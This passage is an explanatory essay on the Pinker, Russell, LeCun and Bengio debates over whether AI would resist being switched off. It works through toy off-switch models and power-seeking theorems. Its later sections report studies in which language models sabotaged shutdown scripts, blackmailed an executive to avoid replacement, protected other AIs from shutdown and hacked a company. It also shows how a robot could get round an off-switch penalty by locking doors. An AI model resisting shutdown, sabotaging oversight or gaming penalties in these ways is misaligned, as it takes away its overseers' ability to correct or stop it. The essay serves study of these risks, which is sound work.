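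Torres's most serious complaint was that the book lists Russell among "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres compared this to calling Darwin a creationist, and Russell confirmed by email that the description was wrong. Pinker also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. Torres disputed this, writing that there were at least 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university.

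Pinker answered in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He called the quotations "apt sayings" and said he had not attributed any position to the people he quoted. This is a fair defence of the Zencey line, because Zencey had agreed in their correspondence that apocalyptic thinking is seductive, adding only that this doesn't make it wrong. The defence is weaker for Bird, because in a newspaper version of the chapter Pinker uses Bird's words to illustrate fatalism, which Pinker considers the greatest danger. It does not work for Russell, because Pinker uses his name in the book as evidence of what experts believe.

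Pinker pointed to Russell's answer to the 2015 Edge question, an essay in which Russell wrote that "there are reasons for optimism". Häggström reread the essay and found that the phrase introduces a list of things people could do to avert the danger. Russell was therefore not saying that there was no danger.

Pinker saw this as a trick. People who spread fear of AI, he wrote, imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards. He answered, "Well, yes; that's the point." So he and Russell agreed that AI needs safeguards, but Pinker took it for granted that engineers would provide them.

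Pinker made the same assumption when he compared AI risk to the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. He noted that many countries and small businesses had not prepared and had no problems either. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres had pointed out that Pinker's own source also reported a US Senate finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, at a cost of about $100 billion, though they may have overspent by 30%. If the warnings led to the repairs, the lack of a crisis does not show that the warnings were wrong. The unprepared countries are better evidence for Pinker, although they don't show that a large bank could have skipped the repairs.

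Each side also questioned the other's good faith. Torres reported that some scholars had begun using the term "AI denialism", and Pinker suggested that Torres was defending a career built on warning people about AI. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) warmly recommended the *Salon* essay. But one of his readers thought the essay had backfired, because the comments on it suggested that people now saw Torres as a nitpicking troublemaker.

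### Twenty minutes in Brussels

Häggström had his own reason to be exasperated. He had sat on a panel with Pinker at the European Parliament on 19 October 2017. Pinker gave the main lecture, arguing that humanity is making progress and can be optimistic, according to *Should we fear the future?* (2017), an account by STOA, the Parliament's science and technology office. In the panel discussion on AI that followed, Häggström explained Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory, including why a sufficiently intelligent machine would probably try to preserve itself even if nobody had programmed it to. Only about 20 minutes later, as he recalled in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* (2017), Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program self-preservation at all costs into a machine.

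Pinker also said in Brussels that people already had nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might make them give up on the future. Häggström thought Pinker might have a point, but replied that if the danger is real, ignoring it is a poor way to protect the future. Pinker's advice for avoiding a paperclip disaster was "don't build such stupid systems!" Advocates would have agreed, but they thought building a system with the right goals was very difficult. In January 2019 Häggström complained that Pinker had learned nothing about the subject since 2014.

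### A phone and a bee

By June 2020 Pinker had learned the argument. He and Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had come out the previous autumn, discussed AI for nearly two hours on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Early on, Pinker said they probably agreed that being intelligent does not by definition give a system any particular goals.

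When the host asked about existential risk, Pinker described two kinds of frightening scenario. In one, an intelligent machine has a will to power. In the other, which he called more common, it pursues some ordinary goal and people die as collateral damage. He dismissed the first by distinguishing the ability to achieve a goal from the goal itself. He added that people who discuss existential risk call this the orthogonality thesis, "a fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction". So he knew that advocates of AI risk held the thesis, and he thought it counted against them.

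Pinker then stated the instrumental argument for self-preservation, that a machine with goal X will try to survive because it can't achieve X if it no longer exists. He called this fallacious, citing as counterexamples his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings.

The phone is a poor counterexample to Omohundro's argument because it does not choose its actions by predicting their results. The argument applies to systems that do, and that are powerful enough to act on their predictions. Pinker's better point was that nobody would buy a phone that whined like a child as its battery ran down. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to remove self-preservation that annoys customers. They have much less reason to remove self-preservation that customers never see, such as resistance that appears only when the machine has a good chance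 of succeeding.

The bee fits the theory. Suppose that a bee's only goal is to have as many living bees in its colony as possible. If it stings a bear, it will die, but it has a one in ten chance of saving 50 others. Stinging saves five bees on average and kills one, so the bee stings. If a passer-by tries to swat it, stinging would kill it and save no others, so it flies away. Real bees don't do this calculation, since natural selection shaped their behaviour, but an agent that did would guard its life except when dying served its goal better. Bostrom had allowed for this when he discussed software for which losing one copy of itself matters little.

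Pinker was attacking a stronger claim, that an intelligent system must by definition maximise its own survival "at all costs". Häggström remembered Pinker's question in Brussels in the same terms. The example of the bee refutes this stronger claim but not Bostrom's thesis. Some advocates had come close to making the stronger claim when they left out Bostrom's qualifications.

### Many goals, one ranking

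Pinker repeated his charge that the collateral damage scenarios refute themselves. Even a car has more than one goal, he said. Its makers want it to get from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He reminded Russell of Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. Pinker had also quoted the remark in his book as though it described the current state of AI research, but Russell had been urging researchers to make it true of their field.

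Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". A machine with many goals still has to combine them to decide which of two possible futures it prefers. Once it can do this for any pair, it has a single ranking, and the danger is that the ranking differs from ours. He thought people would always leave something out when listing their values. For example, nobody mentions the colour of the sky, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

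A medical AI might score its plans from 0 to 10 on cures, savings and patients' comfort, with weights of 10, 2 and 3. Its designers might later add consent as a fourth goal, with a weight of 5.

| Plan | Cures | Savings | Comfort | Total | Consent | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test drugs on volunteers | 5 | 5 | 8 | 84 | 10 | 134 |
| Test drugs on everyone in secret | 9 | 6 | 8 | 126 | 0 | 126 |
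| Trick everyone into signing a consent form | 9 | 5 | 8 | 124 | 10 | 174 |

With three goals, the machine would test drugs on everyone in secret. Adding consent as a fourth goal makes that plan rank lower than using volunteers, so Pinker is right that more goals can help, as Russell also said. But the designers measured consent by counting signatures, so the machine would now trick people into signing. The designers can add honesty as a fifth goal, but they will then have to specify how the machine should measure honesty.

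Russell challenged Pinker to write out the correct list of goals in his next paper, so that others could look for the flaw. Pinker didn't take up the challenge, and said instead that engineers should build tools for specific problems, not general systems that pursue a ranking of futures by any available means. Russell also wanted to give up that design, which he called the standard model and admitted teaching in the first three editions of his textbook. He proposed machines designed to treat what people want as uncertain, but warned that changing people's preferences might be easier for such a machine than satisfying them.

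Neither Pinker nor Russell wanted anyone to build the machine in the scenarios. Pinker thought nobody would, while Russell thought the basic methods of AI research led towards it.

### Both charges tested

Russell said that Pinker was "putting up one straw man after another". The first was the idea that AI would have a will to power, which Russell said no serious thinker on existential risk considered the problem. This is true of Bostrom and Omohundro. But Hillis had written in 2015 that thinking machines would be hungry for power, and later in the conversation Russell praised Hillis's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to a superintelligent machine. Russell had also admitted in 2014 that people made bad arguments in which evil intent emerges. Pinker was describing a view that some people held, and he did not present it as the only one. He would have misrepresented Russell if he had described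 only that view, as he nearly did in his 2014 comment on Edge.

Russell's other complaint was that Pinker used "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. Pinker's statements support this. On the podcast he called a superoptimiser with a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent", and he had told Coyne that such an AI was artificial but not in the least intelligent. In *Enlightenment Wars*, an essay marking the book's first anniversary, he wrote that unless we can engineer an AI to respect our goals and correct its mistakes, "it won't be truly intelligent". He may have been judging AI as a product, since he also called it a tool, and a tool that doesn't do what its user wants is a bad one. But then "intelligent" describes how well the machine suits us, not the skill at finding means to an end that Pinker had called intelligence since 2015. A machine can have that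 skill without suiting us at all.

Pinker denied the charge and correctly pointed out that he had taken one of his examples, an AI that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, from Russell's book. Russell had just said the example was his.

Russell defended such examples by pointing out that nobody calls the philosopher G. E. Moore a naive idiot for arguing that "good" does not simply mean "productive of pleasure". Moore was testing a definition. The AI examples similarly test claims that a simple objective would make AI safe, by showing how that objective could go wrong.

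Pinker called this an excellent argument against giving an all-powerful machine the single goal of making people happy. But he said Russell was attacking a straw man too, because no AI researcher needs to be warned against building such a machine. Russell answered with his challenge to write out the correct goals. He could also have cited Hibbard as a partial example of such a researcher. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines should get their rewards from human happiness, though he did not want happiness reduced to a single number.

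Still, Pinker had a point about the examples, since most of those the public heard involved one goal, no testing and unlimited power. Sotala had already conceded in 2015 that such stories were often misleading. A reader who knew the argument mainly through the paperclip example could reasonably think it depended on an engineer giving a machine one goal and leaving it unsupervised.

### Engineers and tests

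Pinker's strongest remaining argument was that engineers would "test the living daylights" out of a system before giving it control over anything. Russell replied with Intel's Pentium chip, which passed billions of arithmetic tests and still sometimes gave wrong answers. Testing can easily miss rare faults. If a machine makes a dangerous choice once in every ten million decisions, a million tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Once the machine is on sale and making a billion decisions a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous.

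The makers of most products would notice the first few accidents and issue a recall, but Russell was worried about machines more powerful than the people who would have to recall them. He also argued that testing such a machine requires predicting what it will do to the world, not just checking what happens inside it, as with a chip. Methods that prove software correct can't yet make those predictions, and he did not think his own research programme would easily solve the problem.

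Pinker argued that if human reactions are too chaotic for engineers to foresee every failure, they are also too chaotic for a machine to foresee everything we might do to stop it. The machine would have to learn about the world by experiment, and could do so only as fast as events unfold. This is a good reply to stories in which an AI predicts everything, and Russell agreed that some ideas in the field were physically impossible. But to defeat people, a machine needs only to predict better than they do.

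Russell described an exchange with LeCun, then at Facebook, as evidence that competent engineers do choose bad objectives. LeCun had said that only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked about the system that chose posts to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped that objective years before because it was the incorrect one. As Russell told it, the story supports both Russell and Pinker. A company full of experts chose a bad objective, which Pinker thought nobody would do, but then noticed and changed it, as Pinker said engineers would.

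They also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear after Chernobyl had deprived the world of clean energy, while Russell blamed the loss on the industry for paying too little attention to the risks. Pinker thought exaggerated fear of AI was now drawing clever people away from climate change and pandemics. He compared AI catastrophe to toxic killer gerbils, because someone could justify preparing for either by multiplying a minute probability by the value of all future lives. Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them.

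Neither man expected a catastrophe. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or work out how to make the machines safe. In his summary, both of them forecast sunny weather but disagreed about how to make sure of it. Russell's optimism makes Pinker's listing of him as a sceptic look a little less careless than it did in 2019, but the listing was still wrong, because Russell's forecast depended on people taking the danger seriously and acting on it. Pinker acknowledged that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers.

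Both men were also mistaken about the technology. Pinker said deep learning had in some ways already hit a wall. Russell said he just smiled when people proposed to surpass human intelligence by scaling deep learning up another thousandfold. Much larger language models have since acquired many of the abilities that the two men thought would need a different approach. AI companies now openly aim for AGI and sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. This removes one of Pinker's two safeguards, that nobody would want to build a general system, and leaves only the other, that engineers would test it thoroughly.

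### The alpha male returns

In 2022 Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on Aaronson's blog, about whether ever larger models would lead to general intelligence. He again attributed the fear of AI to people projecting alpha-male psychology onto machines. Some LessWrong readers wondered whether he had ever come across instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis, because nothing he wrote in the debate suggested that he had. But two years earlier he had named one of these ideas and explained the other to Russell. He knew the argument that AI would seek to preserve itself, and thought his examples of a phone and a bee refuted it.

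Pinker's critics explained the theory to him again, and he kept arguing against the idea that AI would have a will to power. They could have made more progress by asking him about the bee. When he appeared on the podcast *Honestly* in June 2024, the host introduced the subject as "the moral panic around AI", according to a transcript in The Singju Post.

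## Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, 2014–2019: self-preservation without an instinct for it

Pinker used the phone and the bee against an argument that Russell had been making for years to Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had helped to develop deep learning. LeCun thought machines would not protect themselves, because nobody would build them with an instinct to do so. Russell thought they would not need an instinct, because nearly any goal would give them a reason to protect themselves. In September 2019 they argued about it in the comments under a Facebook post, where LeCun's co-author Zador and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal joined in. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

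### From the BBC to Vanity Fair

LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no scenes out of *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina*, because engineers would not give robots human drives such as hunger, the wish for power or self-preservation. He still allowed for machines with other motives. His slides *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) describe a machine that always acts to optimise an objective. Part of the objective is "hardwired and immutable", and people can train the rest.

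Russell answered LeCun in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, in an article by Maureen Dowd about Elon Musk's fears of AI. He called LeCun's claim "simply and mathematically false". A machine told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, he said, so any goal gives it a reason to stay in existence. He added that if you threaten it on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you", because it has to counter any risk to the coffee.

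The first part of Russell's claim is Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, and it holds for any machine that plans ahead and understands that it can be switched off. The part about killing also requires that the machine is able to kill you, has no easier way around you, and has nothing in its objective that counts against killing you. Russell left these conditions out, and LeCun's later replies were mostly about them.

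Russell also said that people had explained all this to LeCun "in very simple terms". Two years later LeCun, still annoyed, said that Russell had called him stupid.

### Horns, elephants and HAL

In a Scientific American essay published on 26 September 2019, LeCun and Zador wrote that people link intelligence with domination because we are violent primates, and clever individuals rose to the top among our ancestors. But they saw intelligence as an adaptation like horns or claws, useful for many purposes. They suggested that if we had descended from elephants, we might associate it with cooperation, since female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy. Male elephants and orangutans fight over mates, so LeCun and Zador thought dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They argued that AI never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve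 a survival instinct.

Most of this argues against the view that intelligence brings a desire for power, which the main advocates didn't hold. The essay even states something close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". It doesn't mention the argument that survival helps with almost any goal, although one of its examples illustrates that argument. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew in what the authors call an act of self-preservation. HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. HAL may also be frightened, but the mission alone would be reason enough to protect itself.

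Elliot Olds was the first commenter in the Facebook thread to raise the missing argument. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it could make no money while switched off. He said he had never seen LeCun address this point, though LeCun had often written about why we should worry less. LeCun answered only after Bengio asked him to, according to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript on LessWrong. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where engineers were clever enough to build a superintelligence and foolish enough to give it a moronic objective with no safeguards.

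So LeCun had left the argument out of the essay because he thought it unimportant. Readers who assumed he had never heard of it were wrong, but they could not have learned that from the essay.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's comment in the thread described a toy Markov decision process, a model that lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each result and the reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching coffee always includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

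He gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that the button only disables the robot's off switch. Let the coffee be worth *V*, and let the chance *p* that someone switches the robot off before it gets there be 0.02. Designers may also subtract a penalty *c* from the robot's score if it disables the switch.

| Value of the coffee, *V* | Penalty, *c* | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | The robot's choice |
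|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | Disable |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Leave alone |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 | Disable |
| 10 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 9.7 | Leave alone |

Suppose the coffee is worth *V*, the chance of a shutdown is *p*, and the penalty for disabling the off switch is *c*. The robot's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*V* if it leaves the switch alone and *V* − *c* if it disables it, so it disables the switch whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. With no penalty, any chance of a shutdown is enough to make it do this, as Russell claimed. A small penalty can reverse the choice, as LeCun claimed. But if the chance of a shutdown is 2%, a penalty of 0.1 stops the robot from disabling the switch only while the coffee is worth less than 5, and the designers have to know in advance that it will be.

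The designers could make the penalty enormous. A penalty of 1,000 would protect the switch against any coffee order that anyone is likely to place. It is harder to specify which actions to penalise. If the code penalises disabling the switch, the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches the switch in time. It then gets the full reward for the coffee and incurs no penalty. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot might instead ask a visitor to stand in the way, or start its errand while everyone is asleep.

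### LeCun's five replies

LeCun gave five reasons not to worry, which he described as escalating. The first was that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, after which you can turn it off. That is true of a robot that will only fetch one cup, but any useful robot will have more to fetch later, and *V* should include the value of all those future cups. The third row of the table could describe a robot with ten cups to fetch that someone may switch off before the first.

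LeCun's second reply was that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Third, he said engineers would keep a way to add new terms when the machine did something they had not foreseen, as education and laws add terms to people's objectives. He thought this would be much easier than governing people or companies, because we can rewrite a machine's objective directly. But a coffee robot has a reason to block any new term that would make it fetch less coffee, as the sand-counting machine would resist a switch to shells. So LeCun's update mechanism needs its own penalty for blocking changes, and engineers would again have to specify exactly what that penalty covers.

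LeCun's fourth and fifth replies were about what would happen if the safeguards failed. He wrote that a machine is a physical thing that people can attack, and that even a virus can kill someone far more intelligent than itself. He also wrote that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and that with similar computing resources it would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He later compared these defenders to police with jurisdiction only over AI. The claim about specialised machines is plausible for a fixed task such as playing Go, but stopping a superintelligence is not a fixed task, because the defender has to deal with whatever the attacker thinks of.

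LeCun also wrote that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, and asked how else to explain why solitary animals such as orangutans don't dominate. The orangutans are weak evidence, since an animal living alone has little to gain from ruling others. The coffee robot supports his claim better. It will sacrifice at most *pV* to protect itself, which for one cup is 2% of the cup's value, while an animal in terror may sacrifice everything it has. But the robot's limit rises with the value of the task and the chance of a shutdown.

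### Zador and the cost of a fight

Zador questioned a different part of Russell's model, the assumption that the robot's best plan is to kill the human. He argued that killing people would be risky for any robot that wasn't omnipotent, because other people would retaliate. An omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

The same calculation can account for retaliation. If disabling the switch carries a 5% chance that someone notices and stops the robot, then disabling it yields 0.95, while leaving it alone still yields 0.98. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone even without a penalty for disabling it. In general, it resists only when resisting is safer than complying, which is not the case for most machines that exist today.

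Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had only said what was optimal in the model as he defined it. He added that he wants to avoid, among other things, a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off. Zador compared the murderous coffee robot to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, a solution that is correct but hardly the natural one.

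By this point Zador was arguing that it would rarely be optimal to kill *all* humans. Russell's model, which he had offered as "a simple mathematical observation", contained one human and one button, and he had used it only to show that a machine could behave dangerously without having dangerous emotions. Zador was right that the model can't show how often real machines would face such a choice.

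The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) inflated the claim further by introducing the debate with the question of whether AI will "rise up and murder us all". It also said that the coffee robot was essentially Bostrom's paperclip machine. But the coffee robot shows that even a limited goal can make a machine resist being switched off, whereas Bostrom's example is about what an unlimited goal might lead to.

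### Who would leave out the brakes?

LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people: "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked much the same question more gently. She agreed that a coffee machine with the wrong values would be easy to build, but wondered why anyone would build one. She also said that giving machines the right values was still a research challenge.

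Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He gave the example of social media that maximise clicks, which led to the exchange about Facebook that he later recounted to Pinker. LeCun added in the thread that, about two years earlier, Facebook had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell wrote that this "makes my point for me", while LeCun found it unremarkable that a company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

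Russell's next example, climate change, was harder to answer in that way. LeCun had written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He argued that people created corporations to maximise profit, and that fossil fuel companies planned for global warming decades ahead and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. The harm was a side effect of a fixed objective, and the companies were strong enough to resist correction. LeCun regarded corporations as evidence for his side, because societies have long used laws to correct powerful entities. He admitted that this occasionally fails, and called the failure a more immediate existential threat than AI.

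Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives, must do so when bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train the details. He thought they might disagree only about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that somehow could not be modified.

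That states the dispute fairly, except for the word "somehow". Russell had a specific mechanism in mind, the one in his toy model, which gives a machine pursuing a fixed objective a reason to make itself hard to modify.

Russell's own remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, had worked out a simple case. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 unit to its owner, and a 10% chance that the trip will do 5 units of harm, perhaps by scalding a child. If the robot disables its off switch and goes, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch to an owner who will press it only in the harmful case, the expected value is 0.9. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working because the owner knows whether the trip would do harm and the robot doesn't.

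The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the owner being reliable. If the robot is sure the coffee is good and the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, the first row of the table applies again.

### Bengio's summary

In Bengio's summary of the argument, LeCun and Zador say it would be stupid to build in an instinct for dominance. Russell replies that dangerous behaviour can arise without one, from imperfect values and the subgoals a machine sets itself. LeCun and Zador answer that it would be stupid not to program in laws protecting people. Russell fears that some gap between the machine's values and ours will always remain, and that a powerful machine could exploit it as corporations exploit gaps in the law.

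The debate therefore depended on whether people can solve that last problem, and Bengio thought it was not clear that they could. He guessed that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, so people could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. But neither side had offered a probability in the thread. LeCun and Russell also seemed to disagree about how hard the problem was, which different tolerances for risk would not explain.

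Bengio also raised a technical objection to LeCun's suggestion that if an AI became too clever for us to set its objective, an equally powerful AI could set it, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces images and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the generator keeps improving against it, the generator ends up making the same thing over and over. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard's frozen recogniser of smiles.

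LeCun also argued that no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. Until someone had a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that a bad objective will be a problem once a future system gets better at achieving it, and that we can see this without knowing how the system will improve.

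### What the theorems assume

In 2019, Alex Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, trying to prove a version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He later reviewed the debate on his site, TurnTrout, and called it "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he wouldn't have used the exchange to introduce anyone to the subject.

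Turner's main complaint, which applied to both sides, was that whether seeking power is optimal for a machine depends on its environment and its objective. He thought the participants should have fixed the environment, said which objectives they thought likely, and then debated the probability that seeking power would be optimal. Instead, Russell chose an environment where it was optimal, and Zador changed the environment until it no longer was. Turner also faulted the essay's subtitle, which suggests that because evolution produces a survival instinct, something that did not evolve will not have one. But he thought the essay had raised a good question about why we would give a machine an objective that rewards seeking power, since we choose the objective.

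Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues published their theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, suppose a robot can end up in one of four states. In one it is off, and in the other three it is on and doing different things. Four different values can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best plan is to stay on. The theorems generalise this using symmetries in the environment. If one choice keeps open all the options that another does, up to a relabelling of the states, plus some extra ones, then the first choice is better under most objectives.

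The count depends on how the environment is arranged. If the robot could also choose between being stored, sold and recycled, there would be three ways to be off and three to be on, and only half of all assignments would favour staying on. The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent understands completely, an agent that always finds the best plan, and a definition of "most" that counts every reshuffling of values equally. Goertzel's objection that nobody builds a random mind applies here too, because designers don't pick objectives by shuffling values. The theorems can't be used to predict what the objective they did pick will favour.

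Turner came to doubt the connection between his mathematics and real training. In a preface added to his review, he rejects the idea that a reward given in training specifies the trained system's goal. He thinks rewards shape a network's internal workings but don't necessarily make the network pursue reward. This is close to LeCun's remark that the systems of 2019 carried out their tasks without regard to the objective.

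In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires will tend to make. He finds that the agent leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later.

The first tendency arises because the value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and an average of random numbers is seldom very high. When an agent compares several options, the one with a single certain result is therefore more often the best. The third tendency would count against being switched off if that left the agent with nothing to choose. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the three tendencies he did find only weakly support a forecast of catastrophe. His assumption of random desires,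 like Turner's, makes the result hard to apply to machines that people train for a purpose. An agent trained to make money has far more reason to gather resources than one with random desires.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. In Turner's theorems, power is roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. Pac-Man keeps power in this sense by avoiding the ghosts, and a robot can keep it by staying plugged in, without either taking anything from anyone. To predict a catastrophe, one must also show that a machine would gain by taking power from people and that it could do so. This objection doesn't refute Russell's coffee robot example, because that robot does act against a person, but it means that the general theorems can't show how common such robots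 will be.

### Language models and the off switch

The autonomous machines LeCun discussed now exist in some form, and researchers have tested whether they resist being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research describe one such test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a model a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could edit the folder containing the shutdown script.

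In early runs, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 attempts despite instructions to allow the shutdown, while the Claude and Gemini models that Palisade tested never did. In the full study, which covered more models and wordings, the sabotage rate reached 97% in some conditions. Models resisted more when the prompt suggested that their own survival was at stake. To the researchers' surprise, they also resisted more when the developer's standing instructions, rather than the user's message, told them to allow shutdown.

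Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its assigned task. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, resistance disappeared, in o3 as well. Palisade then tested its own clearer instructions, and most models resisted far less, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still resisted some of the time.

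The ambiguity explanation makes a survival instinct less likely, but it also fits the coffee robot well. The model had a task that a shutdown would have interrupted, and its instructions did not make clear enough how much the shutdown mattered. Adding one sentence to them worked like the penalty in the second row of the table. LeCun could say that this was an easy fix, and Russell could answer that the original instructions had looked clear enough to the people who wrote them.

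In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an AI with access to a company's email found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options. In a version where the model could say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed him 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and about 7% when it said it was being tested.

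Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) described a similar test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it an email saying that the company was shutting it down for that reason, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton had summed up the result as "They want to survive like we do." But when the magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. In 2019, LeCun had attacked claims like Hinton's summary, and Russell had replied with the same explanation that Hinton later gave the magazine.

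A third explanation, which neither LeCun nor Russell raised in 2019, is that language models may pick up self-preservation by imitating the writing of people, whom evolution did shape. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio writes that nobody gives a system the goal of surviving. It arises as a means to other goals, and imitation may reinforce it because self-preservation is everywhere in human writing. In a May 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he cited tests in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect *other* AIs from being shut down. He said it isn't clear how that would help a model with its own task, but it is a very human thing to do. Russell also warned in November that systems trained on human data could learn to preserve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation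 instinct* (2026).

If so, the 2019 essay was wrong for a reason its critics missed. A machine may have something like an inherited instinct even though nobody decided to build one in. This danger would also differ from the one in the toy model. A penalty that outweighs *pV* stops a robot that calculates, but it may not stop a system that resists because people in stories do, since that system may not be calculating anything.

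LeCun remains unworried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them. Russell would probably agree with the first claim, since his coffee robot also does exactly as asked. The second is in tension with LeCun's question about the brakes, because competent engineers had included some and they failed.

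The older misreading also survives. The summary of Human Progress's essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* says that the instrumental convergence thesis "over-analogizes AI with biologically evolved organisms", though the thesis was meant to avoid that analogy. But the essay also makes LeCun's stronger argument about design, that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control.

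### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

Bengio had become far more worried since 2019, and he and LeCun had taken opposite sides in the Munk debate of 2023. In February 2026 they both spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, and this time LeCun was defending goals. In a post reproduced on the blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that Bengio wanted AI systems to make predictions "without any goal", as an idealised scientist would. LeCun disagreed because he thought a system needs an objective to be useful. In his view, language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems built so that they can only fulfil the goals we give them, within safety guardrails.

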